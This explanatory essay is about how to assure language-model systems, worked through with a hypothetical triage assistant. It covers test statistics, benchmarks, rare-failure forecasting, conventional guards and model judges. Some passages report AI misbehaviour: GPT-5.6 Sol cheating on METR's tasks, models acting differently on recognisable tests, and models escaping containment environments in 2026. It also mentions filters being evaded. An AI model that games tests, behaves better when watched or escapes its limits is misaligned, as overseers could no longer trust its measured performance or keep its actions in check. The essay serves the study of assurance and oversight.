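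HIP-LLM makes these weights explicit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading-comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly in one reading set and 55% in the other, so its overall reading score depends heavily on the weights. The score is about 87% if the harder set makes up 10% of the reading tasks, and about 59% if it makes up 90%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers the score only from 89% to 85%.

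The 55% may be a mistake, since elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second on that test, but the principle doesn't depend on it. The paper's simulation, in which the researchers knew the true success rate was 58.6%, is less persuasive. Using the wrong weights moved the estimates by less than a percentage point, and with large samples the right weights did slightly worse. A bigger difference between the two sets of weights would have made for a better test.

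The researchers also had no real operational profile. They set the weights by the size of each benchmark, which gave reading comprehension 85% of the total, and they warn against doing this for a real deployment. A supplier of a general-purpose model would have to estimate a profile for everything its customers do. The triage company's job is easier because it can count what its own patients ask, but its profile will still change during a flu outbreak, or if patients learn which words get them an earlier appointment.

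### Many answers to a few questions

The formula 3/p also assumes independent draws. Running the same message many times gives a precise failure rate for that message, but doesn't show how the model handles others. Suppose the company sends 30 messages 1,000 times each and sees no failures. If the assistant either always gets a message right or always gets it wrong, those 30,000 tests provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate across messages is about one in ten.

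Repetition is also useful because a model may give a safe answer once and an unsafe one later. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts about topics such as fraud, weapons and privacy. Each model answered each prompt three times in the first stage, as it might in an ordinary benchmark, and up to 100 times in the second. For each model, the proportion of prompts with no failures was lower in the second stage, as one would expect with more chances to fail.

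The main comparison is between Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. In the first stage, they scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the second, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides important differences between models.

But repetition can't explain most of that gap. An average of three answers per prompt is noisier than an average of 100, but not consistently higher. On the paper's own scoring scale, Gemma's repeated answers score about 0.88, far below 0.978. Something else probably differed between the stages, perhaps the method of converting the judge's verdicts into scores. The experiment is good evidence that a few safe answers to a prompt don't guarantee that later ones will be safe, but weaker evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate average safety.

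Conversations create another kind of dependence, because a model's earlier exchanges may affect its later answers. HIP-LLM therefore requires each task to start in a fresh session. The triage company can treat a whole consultation as one demand and clear the history afterwards. If the assistant remembers returning patients, or can use tools that leave lasting changes, the company needs a more complicated statistical model. Even with fresh sessions, failures can cluster in use. In a heatwave, for example, hundreds of patients may describe dizziness in similar words, so a single weakness could produce many misses in a week.

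### What counts as a failure

Littlewood and Strigini's point about the oracle is especially important for language models, because people can disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Broadwater applied three definitions of failure to the same answers. The narrowest counts only harmful content, the middle one adds answers that don't clearly refuse a harmful request, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

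| Definition | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but whether it is two or eleven times worse depends on what the assurer wants to prevent. A health service might regard gibberish as harmless because patients would notice it, or as dangerous because it would delay them.

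In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had a more extreme version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models programming tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or uses a loophole as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

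Research & Development World reports the results under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval is wide partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that discarding attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. More tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to count cheating attempts, which depends on the claim being assessed. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might count a cheating attempt as a success, while someone who wants to rely on its work should count it as a failure.

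The triage company has to settle similar questions, such as whether to count "see a doctor today, but call an ambulance if the pain spreads" as a miss or accept it as a sensible warning. It should write down its rule before looking at the results.

The oracle can also be wrong. If it detects only a fraction s of the failures, the company needs about 3/(ps) tests instead of 3/p. If clinicians spot 60% of missed emergencies, for example, the company needs 50,000 tests instead of 30,000. This correction works only if the clinicians' misses are random. If they make the same mistake as the assistant, such as treating a woman's heart attack as anxiety, more tests won't reveal the mistake. A clinician reading a transcript may also be unable to tell whether the patient had an emergency, in which case the company needs the later diagnosis from hospital records.

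### Benchmarks and recognisable tests

Most published evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to mark the answers. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they can't support a bound on failures unless their tasks resemble real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite reviews that criticise medical benchmarks for missing important parts of factual accuracy and clinical reasoning, and safety benchmarks for being narrow and easy to game.

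Mistakes in the answer key limit what a benchmark can show. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a perfect model scores 99.5%, so the score cannot establish a failure rate below one in 1,000. Experts could recheck every question on which the model and the key disagree, but they would still miss questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, is harder to detect. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them, with their answers, were in the model's training data. If the model gets all of those right and 90% of the others, it scores 93%. Real patients' cases are new to it, so its failure rate on them is closer to 10% than 7%. The triage company can't search its supplier's training data for the questions. It could write its own questions and keep them private, but running the test sends them to the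 supplier's computers, so it would want a contract that forbids the supplier from training on them.

A model may also respond differently to text that looks like a test, even without any intention to deceive. Test messages tend to be tidy and complete, and if training rewarded careful answers to such messages, the model may answer them more carefully than it answers a misspelt message from a patient. A model that learned to exploit weaknesses in its training tasks may also exploit weaknesses in tests, as METR's results suggest.

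Suppose the assistant picks up signs of a test in 90% of test cases and never misses an emergency in those. Then only the other 10% are informative, and 30,000 passes provide only as much evidence as 3,000. If the signs are present in every test, no number of passes is evidence about ordinary use. The company can reduce this risk by testing with real messages, after removing names and other personal details. It should also compare the failure rate in its tests with the rate when the assistant runs silently beside the nurses. A large difference would mean that the tests weren't representative, even if nobody could explain why.

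### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may want to predict failures that are too rare to appear in any practical test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to do this using test results from before the first failure. Two messages can both get safe answers even though one was far more likely to get an unsafe answer. The researchers therefore estimate each message's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more messages.

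They assume that, among the riskiest messages, the relationship follows a power law. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds, then

−log Q(n) ≈ C n⁻ᵇ

for some constants C and b. Each tenfold increase in the number of messages therefore multiplies −log Q by the same amount. Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a one in a million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Using logarithms to base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Among 10,000 messages it should fall by another third to 2.67, which is about one in 470. Among 100,000 it should be about one in 60.

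Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking models how to make the substance. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample, then compared its forecast with the riskiest query in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

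Across all their sample sizes and models, that figure was 72%, and some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which could make a developer overconfident. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce such instructions in more than half of its answers.

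The triage company could use this method to find the messages most likely to cause a missed emergency and have clinicians study them. It should be more cautious about using a forecast as its main evidence for a bound. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the small and large samples came from the same source. If real patients write in ways missing from the sample, the forecast doesn't cover them. The forecast also assumes that the power law holds for the rarest cases, which nobody has observed.

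### Learning from incidents

Experience in use avoids some of these difficulties because the messages are real. Aviation relies on it heavily. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and the US regulator can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

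This works only if someone finds out about the failures. The crew notices when an aircraft loses altitude without warning, but the company may never hear about a patient who takes an antacid for a heart attack. The patient may recover without learning what happened, go to another hospital, or die at home. If the company learns of only one missed emergency in five, then handling 30,000 emergencies over a year and a half without a reported failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 2,000. Matching consultations to hospital admissions would find many more of the missed emergencies. The company could also investigate near misses, such as cases where patients ignored the assistant's advice and went to the emergency department.

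The repair is harder too, because a new sentence in the prompt or more fine-tuning could change the assistant's answers to other patients. An incident can still reveal a hazard that nobody had considered, and the company can add similar cases to its tests.

### When the model changes

Evidence from testing and operational experience depends on the system staying the same. After the supplier updates the assistant, its clean record applies only to the old version. The assurer has no argument from the design for applying any of that record to the new version, so she has to start again.

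Frequent updates can make the triage claim impossible to establish from use alone. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version will handle about 10,000 emergencies. Even with no failures, that would establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below three in 10,000, which is three times the limit.

When the company reruns its tests on a new version, judging the answers takes most of the effort, and clinicians could save time by reviewing only the cases where the recommendation has changed. But the company also has to notice updates that the supplier doesn't announce. It could send the assistant the same 200 messages every day and compare the answers. If an update changes the recommendation for 1% of messages like these, there is an 87% chance that it will change at least one of the 200 recommendations. Answers also vary by chance, so the company would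 first need to know how much they differ when nothing has changed.

Stored consultations are less useful than single messages for testing a new version of an assistant. The old version may have asked where the pain was, so the transcript contains the patient's reply to that question. If the new version asks how long the pain has lasted, the transcript doesn't contain an answer.

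## Checks that do not rely on AI

When a supplier updates its model, most of the triage company's test results go out of date, but any component the company built separately stays the same. Engineers who can't assure a model can put such a component between the model and whatever it might harm, and assure the component instead. This approach predates language models. In the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a verified baseline controller takes over when the system nears danger.

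Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, prefer "safe use of AI" to trying to build "safe AI". They treat the learned part as an untrusted black box that proposes actions, and rely on a component outside it to permit, limit or replace those actions. If that component contains no AI, engineers can assure it in the traditional way.

### Keeping an aircraft from stalling

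The York white paper on guardrails illustrates this with an aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, and the aircraft loses much of its lift. An AI system that flies the aircraft might command a pull-up sharp enough to cause this, so engineers add a conventional limiter, which works in four steps:

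1. Sensors measure the airspeed and the angle of attack.
2. The limiter calculates how hard the aircraft can pull up while keeping a margin from the stall.
3. It compares the AI's command with that limit.
4. If the command is within the limit, the limiter passes it on. Otherwise it sends the limit instead.

The calculation can be very short. If Vₛ is the lowest speed at which the aircraft can fly level, then at speed V its wings can lift up to (V/Vₛ)² times its weight before they stall. With a 20% margin on speed, the limit is

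(V / 1.2Vₛ)².

Suppose Vₛ is 100 knots and the aircraft is flying at 180. The limit is then 2.25 times the aircraft's weight, so if the AI commands three times the weight, the limiter sends 2.25 times instead. A real limiter would also have to allow for the aircraft's changing weight, its flaps and any ice on the wings. It can measure the same danger more directly using the angle of attack.

With the limiter, an assurer has to show that the sensors are accurate, the formula is right for this aircraft, the code calculates it correctly, and the AI has no other route to the controls. Engineers have established methods for all of this. The assurer no longer has to show that the AI almost never commands a manoeuvre that stalls the aircraft. The claim about stalling would hold even if the commands were random, so it still holds when the AI is replaced by a new version.

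To be useful, the AI still has to fly the aircraft where it is supposed to go without constantly triggering the limiter. Ordinary testing can support the claim that it does, because a failure causes delay and discomfort rather than deaths.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that very strong claims are possible for the whole system when engineers have good reason to think the guard has no faults at all. Suppose the AI commands a stall on one flight in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that the limiter has no fault that would let such a command through. Even if a faulty limiter never worked, the probability of a stall on a given flight would be at most

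1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

This assumes that the AI's commands don't depend on whether the limiter has a fault, which is plausible if different people built the two. It would be a stronger assumption that two imperfect systems fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can validate that, because some situations are hard for both. The result is a degree of confidence, though, and doesn't predict how often flights will stall. If the limiter turns out to be faulty, one flight in 1,000 could stall.

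A limiter can also cause accidents. In the 737 MAX crashes, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading, and conventional software responded by pushing the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the safety case to include separate arguments for the check and for whatever the system does when the check fails.

### When the check intervenes too often

Simple guards tend to intervene crudely. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a self-driving car identifies a cardboard box ahead and would drive over it, but its emergency backup detects only an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding an intermediate system, which could have changed lanes early as a precaution.

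This arrangement comes from nuclear power stations, which have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces how often emergency shutdowns happen, because they are disruptive and expensive. In the car, the equivalent of the limitation system could use AI even though its assurance would be weak, because it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

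*SAGE-LLM* (2026) reports that removing a mathematical safety filter from a drone controlled by a language model made flights significantly less safe, while using the filter alone was safer but completed fewer tasks. A model can sometimes adapt when a check stops it. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a real drone flight in which the geofence, the boundary of the airspace the drone may use, blocked a command and the model recovered in one turn.

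### Lookup tables and permissions

The triage company's assistant produces words, so a check on it can't use a physical measurement such as angle of attack. The company could still use a lookup table of phrases such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe", and hand the conversation to a nurse whenever one appears. Engineers could easily assure this software, but it would tend to catch the cases that the model already handles well. In the earlier example, where a tenth of emergencies are described vaguely, a table that caught every typical description and no vague ones would reduce the overall miss rate only from 2.09 to 2 in 10,000.

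Changing the service might work better. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers sometimes adjust a system's concept to make a simple guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track. The triage company could require every patient to answer fixed questions before typing anything, including whether they have chest pain or tightness. A table would then set the minimum urgency for each set of answers, and the assistant could recommend more urgent care but never less. The table would work like the aircraft limiter, but with a minimum instead of a maximum.

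The company could then prove that no adult who ticks the chest-pain box gets advice to stay at home, but it still couldn't be sure that everyone having a heart attack would tick the box. False alarms would also be common. If one patient in ten ticked it and only one in 50 needed emergency care, at least four in five of those who ticked it would go to hospital unnecessarily. Sending everyone who ticked the box to a nurse first would be more practical, if enough nurses were available.

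Permission limits restrict what a model can do rather than what it can write. The triage company might let its assistant read the appointments calendar but not patients' records, and book appointments but not cancel them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check can enforce before an action that nobody can undo. One of the examples is an assistant that must not send any recipient more than a certain amount of money in a day. The check keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a payment only if

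amount already sent + new payment ≤ daily limit.

The check can also enforce a rule that the assistant must send nothing after its user withdraws access. Both rules work because any violation happens at a particular moment, when the check can block the action. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation can't be enforced this way, because the confirmation hasn't happened yet when the assistant proposes the payment. If the check allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may be stopping one that the assistant would have confirmed.

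Some rules depend on what a message means, and any check of such a rule will sometimes be wrong. Ray's assistant, for example, must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Conventional software can compare an address with the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement. Ray's basic result also assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. That is often close enough to the truth for a payment, but blocking a triage assistant's answer could leave someone who is having a heart attack waiting for advice.

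Permission limits also work only if the model cannot get around them. In 2026, models escaped from test environments that AI developers had built to contain them, so the limits themselves need assurance.

### Plans that a program can verify

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools such as a booking system to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent can write its plan in a form that conventional software can check before the agent acts. Proving properties of a plan with about ten steps is far easier than proving properties of the network that produced it.

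*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's plans without relying on AI. The model writes its plan in a small programming language that makes the order of the steps and the conditions for each one explicit. A verification program called Dafny then tries to prove that every tool will get valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it follows the rules. In one example, before an airline's agent cancels a reservation, it must check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The model's plan is to look up the reservation, check that the passenger booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancel it. Dafny finds that this plan can reach the cancellation without the required check, so the model has to revise it.

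Because the agent might not follow its plan, a separate monitor compares each action with the rules just before the agent takes it. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative. The monitor also covers cases where the verifier couldn't complete its proof within the allowed number of attempts.

He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 207 tasks. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, counting only tasks that it completed without breaking a rule:

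| Tasks | Success without checks | Success with Soteria | Cost per task without checks | Cost per task with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail orders | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule on any task, whereas the best other method avoided violations on 93% of tasks. The monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that the monitor works as designed. The monitor was necessary for that score, because GPT-5.4-mini with verified plans but no monitor still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks.

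An assurer would want to know whether the rules are correct. A language model drafted them, and the researchers spent a few hours on each set of tasks comparing them with the written policies. While auditing the results later, the researchers found missing or incorrect rules. Any remaining mistake in the rules would let an agent break the airline's policy and still get a perfect score.

Strict rules can also stop useful work. Opus completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks without checks, counting runs that broke a rule, compared with 18.6% under Soteria. Some of the violations may have been harmless, since one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it.

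### Good and bad conventional checks

Simpler checks can also help. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent on airline tasks from the same benchmark. The booking system accepted any properly formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. Of the agent's failures, 78% left the database wrong without producing an error message. Adding four short programs that checked requests against the database raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement.

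Most of the benefit came from one program, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another program blocked 42 baggage changes, only two of them correctly. Both programs were conventional and predictable, so avoiding AI was not enough to make a check accurate. The cancellation program also had a reliable source of information. In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents got this task right at most once in 16 attempts without the checks and every time with them, because the program used the database and ignored the customer's story.

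Blocking an action didn't always help the agent complete the task. In one case the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also designed their checks to let the agent's request through if a check crashed. That avoids false alarms in an experiment, but a safety engineer would usually want a crashed check to block the request.

Other researchers disagree about how much these checks help. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports perfect compliance with no loss of usefulness compared with existing guardrails. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it measured on the family of benchmarks that Reddy and colleagues used. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) also found a persistent gap between safety and capability. The results probably depend on how often an agent would otherwise break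 a rule and whether its tools already stop it from doing so. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit on retail tasks, where the tools already enforced many of the rules.

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), checks that run while an agent works generally guarantee the safety of only one or a few steps at a time, and a task can be unsafe even if every step is safe. For example, the triage assistant could ask 20 reasonable questions in a row and delay an ambulance by ten minutes.

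### What a conventional check needs

The aircraft limiter works because sensors can measure how close the aircraft is to a stall before it stalls. The sensors don't depend on the AI, and there is a safe alternative to the AI's command. A check that lacks any one of these advantages will support a much weaker claim.

Checks are easiest to fit in when the task is not urgent. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which Anthropic's Claude models chose the route. Because the rover could wait, engineers had time to run the commands through a virtual copy of it and verify more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars. Two successful drives provide little evidence about how often such plans fail.

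A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs reliable information about the road. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its software kept reclassifying her, for example as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and never established which way she was moving. Even a perfectly written guard using the same information would have had no predicted path to check for a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guards use no AI, from "unassuredly guarded" ones, whose guards depend on it, usually to perceive their surroundings. A drone kept inside a geofence by conventional navigation is assuredly guarded, but most self-driving cars in traffic can't be.

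The York white paper's sepsis example lacks more of these advantages. An AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can harm a patient before anyone detects the error. Even if a monitor measures blood pressure continuously, a bad dose changes the readings only after it has affected the patient. On the aircraft, by contrast, the angle of attack rises before the wing stalls, which gives the limiter time to act.

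A conventional program could reject any dose above a fixed maximum, which would catch a misplaced decimal point. But a dose that suits one patient may be wrong for another, and a program that could reliably tell the difference would have to solve the problem the hospital wanted AI to solve. Blocking the recommendation could also cause harm by delaying treatment for sepsis, so the hospital would need a doctor ready to decide instead.

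The triage company's website can't take the measurements that a hospital uses to detect a heart attack, so it has to rely on what patients report. A check can enforce a rule about those reports, but the company needs separate evidence about how often they are right.

### Ranking the controls

In the York white paper, McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli tentatively rank risk controls on five levels, but they have doubts about the order. The order is difficult to settle because two external checks, such as one on cancellations and one on baggage, can be the same kind of software and still differ enormously in accuracy. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data, which is an intrinsic control, may also work better for some hazards than an external filter that looks for forbidden words. An assurer therefore can't use a control's place in the ranking as evidence that it works in a particular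 system.

The lowest level in the ranking is for cases, perhaps involving language models, in which neither intrinsic nor extrinsic control is available. Uses at this level have no control to rank, although they may be the ones that most need it. The word "guardrail" is most popular among people who work with language models, where the white paper suggests that real controls may be hardest to find.

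Whether a language model belongs on that level depends heavily on its use. If it books appointments, conventional software can check every booking against the calendar. If it gives open-ended medical advice, such software can limit the length of the answer and block certain words, but it can't verify that the advice is right. A company that offers this service needs another model or a person to check the answers.

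## Checks made by other models and by people

Suppose the triage assistant tells a patient that his symptoms sound like acid reflux, and that he should take an antacid and see a doctor if they last more than a week. The same reply could be good advice for one patient and fatal for another, so a checker has to compare it with what the patient wrote. People and other language models can do this, but both make mistakes.

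### How filters and judges work

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes three open-source guardrails as they worked at the time. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations. It takes the user's message, the main model's answer and a list of categories that its owner has written, then predicts which categories apply. The triage company could add a category such as "tells someone with possible heart symptoms to wait" without retraining anything.

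Nvidia's NeMo converts a message into a list of numbers, finds the stored examples whose numbers are closest, and follows the script attached to them, calling a language model at several points. Guardrails AI checks whether an answer has the required format, and developers can add classifiers for problems such as toxic language. When Guardrails AI finds an error, it writes a new prompt asking the model to try again.

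Dong and colleagues point out that Llama Guard's reliability is not guaranteed, because its classifications depend on how well a language model understands the categories. People can also get around filters, sometimes just by using unusual wording.

A model judge has the broader job of deciding whether an answer meets a set of criteria, called a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found two common kinds of mistakes among leading models in this role. They sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and sometimes added requirements that weren't in the rubric, such as particular wording. In triage, the first kind of mistake would let bad advice through and the second would block good advice.

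An assurer needs to know a checker's miss rate, which is the share of bad answers it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good answers it blocks. Suppose the assistant handles a million consultations a year, including 20,000 emergencies, and fails to recognize 1% of the emergencies. A checker with a 10% miss rate would catch 180 of those 200 failures. If its false-alarm rate were 2%, it would also block about 20,000 good answers, so only about one in 112 blocked answers would be bad.

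### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose instead that the company uses a second model as the checker, and that it fails to notice 1% of emergencies. If the two models' failures are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of emergencies. That is one in 10,000, so the company would just meet its claim with two models that are each a hundred times too unreliable.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures occur on the same cases. Those shared failures affect 0.1% of emergencies. Each model also fails on another 0.9%, and these failures coincide by chance in 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of emergencies. In total, both models fail on about 0.11% of emergencies, which is eleven times both the earlier rate and the company's limit.

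If p is the failure rate of each model and s is the share of failures they have in common, the probability that both fail is about

sp + (1 − s)²p².

| Share of failures in common | Both fail, if each fails on 1% | Both fail, if each fails on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

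For small p the first term dominates, so a checker that shares a tenth of the model's failures can reduce them at most tenfold, however well it catches the rest. Assuming independence also becomes more misleading as models become more reliable. When each model fails on 0.1% of cases and they share a tenth of their failures, joint failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

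Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply failure rates in this way. They doubt that cases that are hard for every system become scarce as engineers deal with more of them. They borrow an example from Philip Koopman. A system with 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands, will fail about once in a million demands. So will a system with 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If two models have many rare faults, tests may find almost none of the faults they share.

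### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

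These percentages don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. They are most relevant to a checker that answers the question itself and compares its answer with the model's, since the comparison still flags a problem if the two are wrong in different ways. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the one used for marking, especially those from the same company.

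Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so if they agreed 91% of the time, κ would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

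Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they can't say what causes it.

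Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

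independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, although Kohli calculated that independent judges would all be wrong on less than one.

Even disagreement among the judges was a poor indicator of error. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. By Kohli's counts, sending every disputed pair to a person would catch about 90% of the wrong majority verdicts, but it would also send the person about 60% of the correct ones. The sentences were often ambiguous and the individual judges were wrong about 30% of the time, so the same correlation might not hold for models that are wrong 1% of the time.

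A majority vote also often did worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models:

| Task | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's main set of sentence pairs | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli's second set of sentence pairs | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli's test of choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
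| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide the outcomes of prediction markets. Voting improved accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with the roughly nine points expected if the models' errors had been independent.

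Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a panel gets the same question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 questions in one set (3.3%) and six in another (3.0%), far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. These counts are small enough that one or two mistakes in the answer key would change the percentages noticeably.

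In the study of rubrics, however, three leading judges' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on average for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. A checker with so little overlap could give the company useful protection. But if it let through 16% of the assistant's missed emergencies, it could reduce them only by a factor of about six.

### What would show that a checker is different enough

The most useful number is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, given that the model got it wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of accepting a wrong answer as

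P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong),

and recommends measuring the overlap in errors directly. A checker's score on somebody else's benchmark doesn't give the second factor, because the mistakes in the benchmark may be easier to notice than the triage assistant's.

To show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts no more than 1% of the assistant's missed emergencies, the company would need to test the checker on about 300 of them, and it would have to catch them all. If the assistant misses 1% of emergencies, the company would have to test it on about 30,000 to find 300 misses, which is as many as it would need to test the whole arrangement directly. It could collect misses faster by using difficult cases, but the checker might do better or worse on those than on the misses that occur in use. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can establish modest confidence that two systems fail independently,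 and can find signs that they don't. The company would need only a few dozen of the assistant's misses to find out if the checker fails on a large share of them too.

It helps to have a different model check a model's answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written each one. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. But models from different companies can share a weakness, for instance because they learned from mostly the same web pages.

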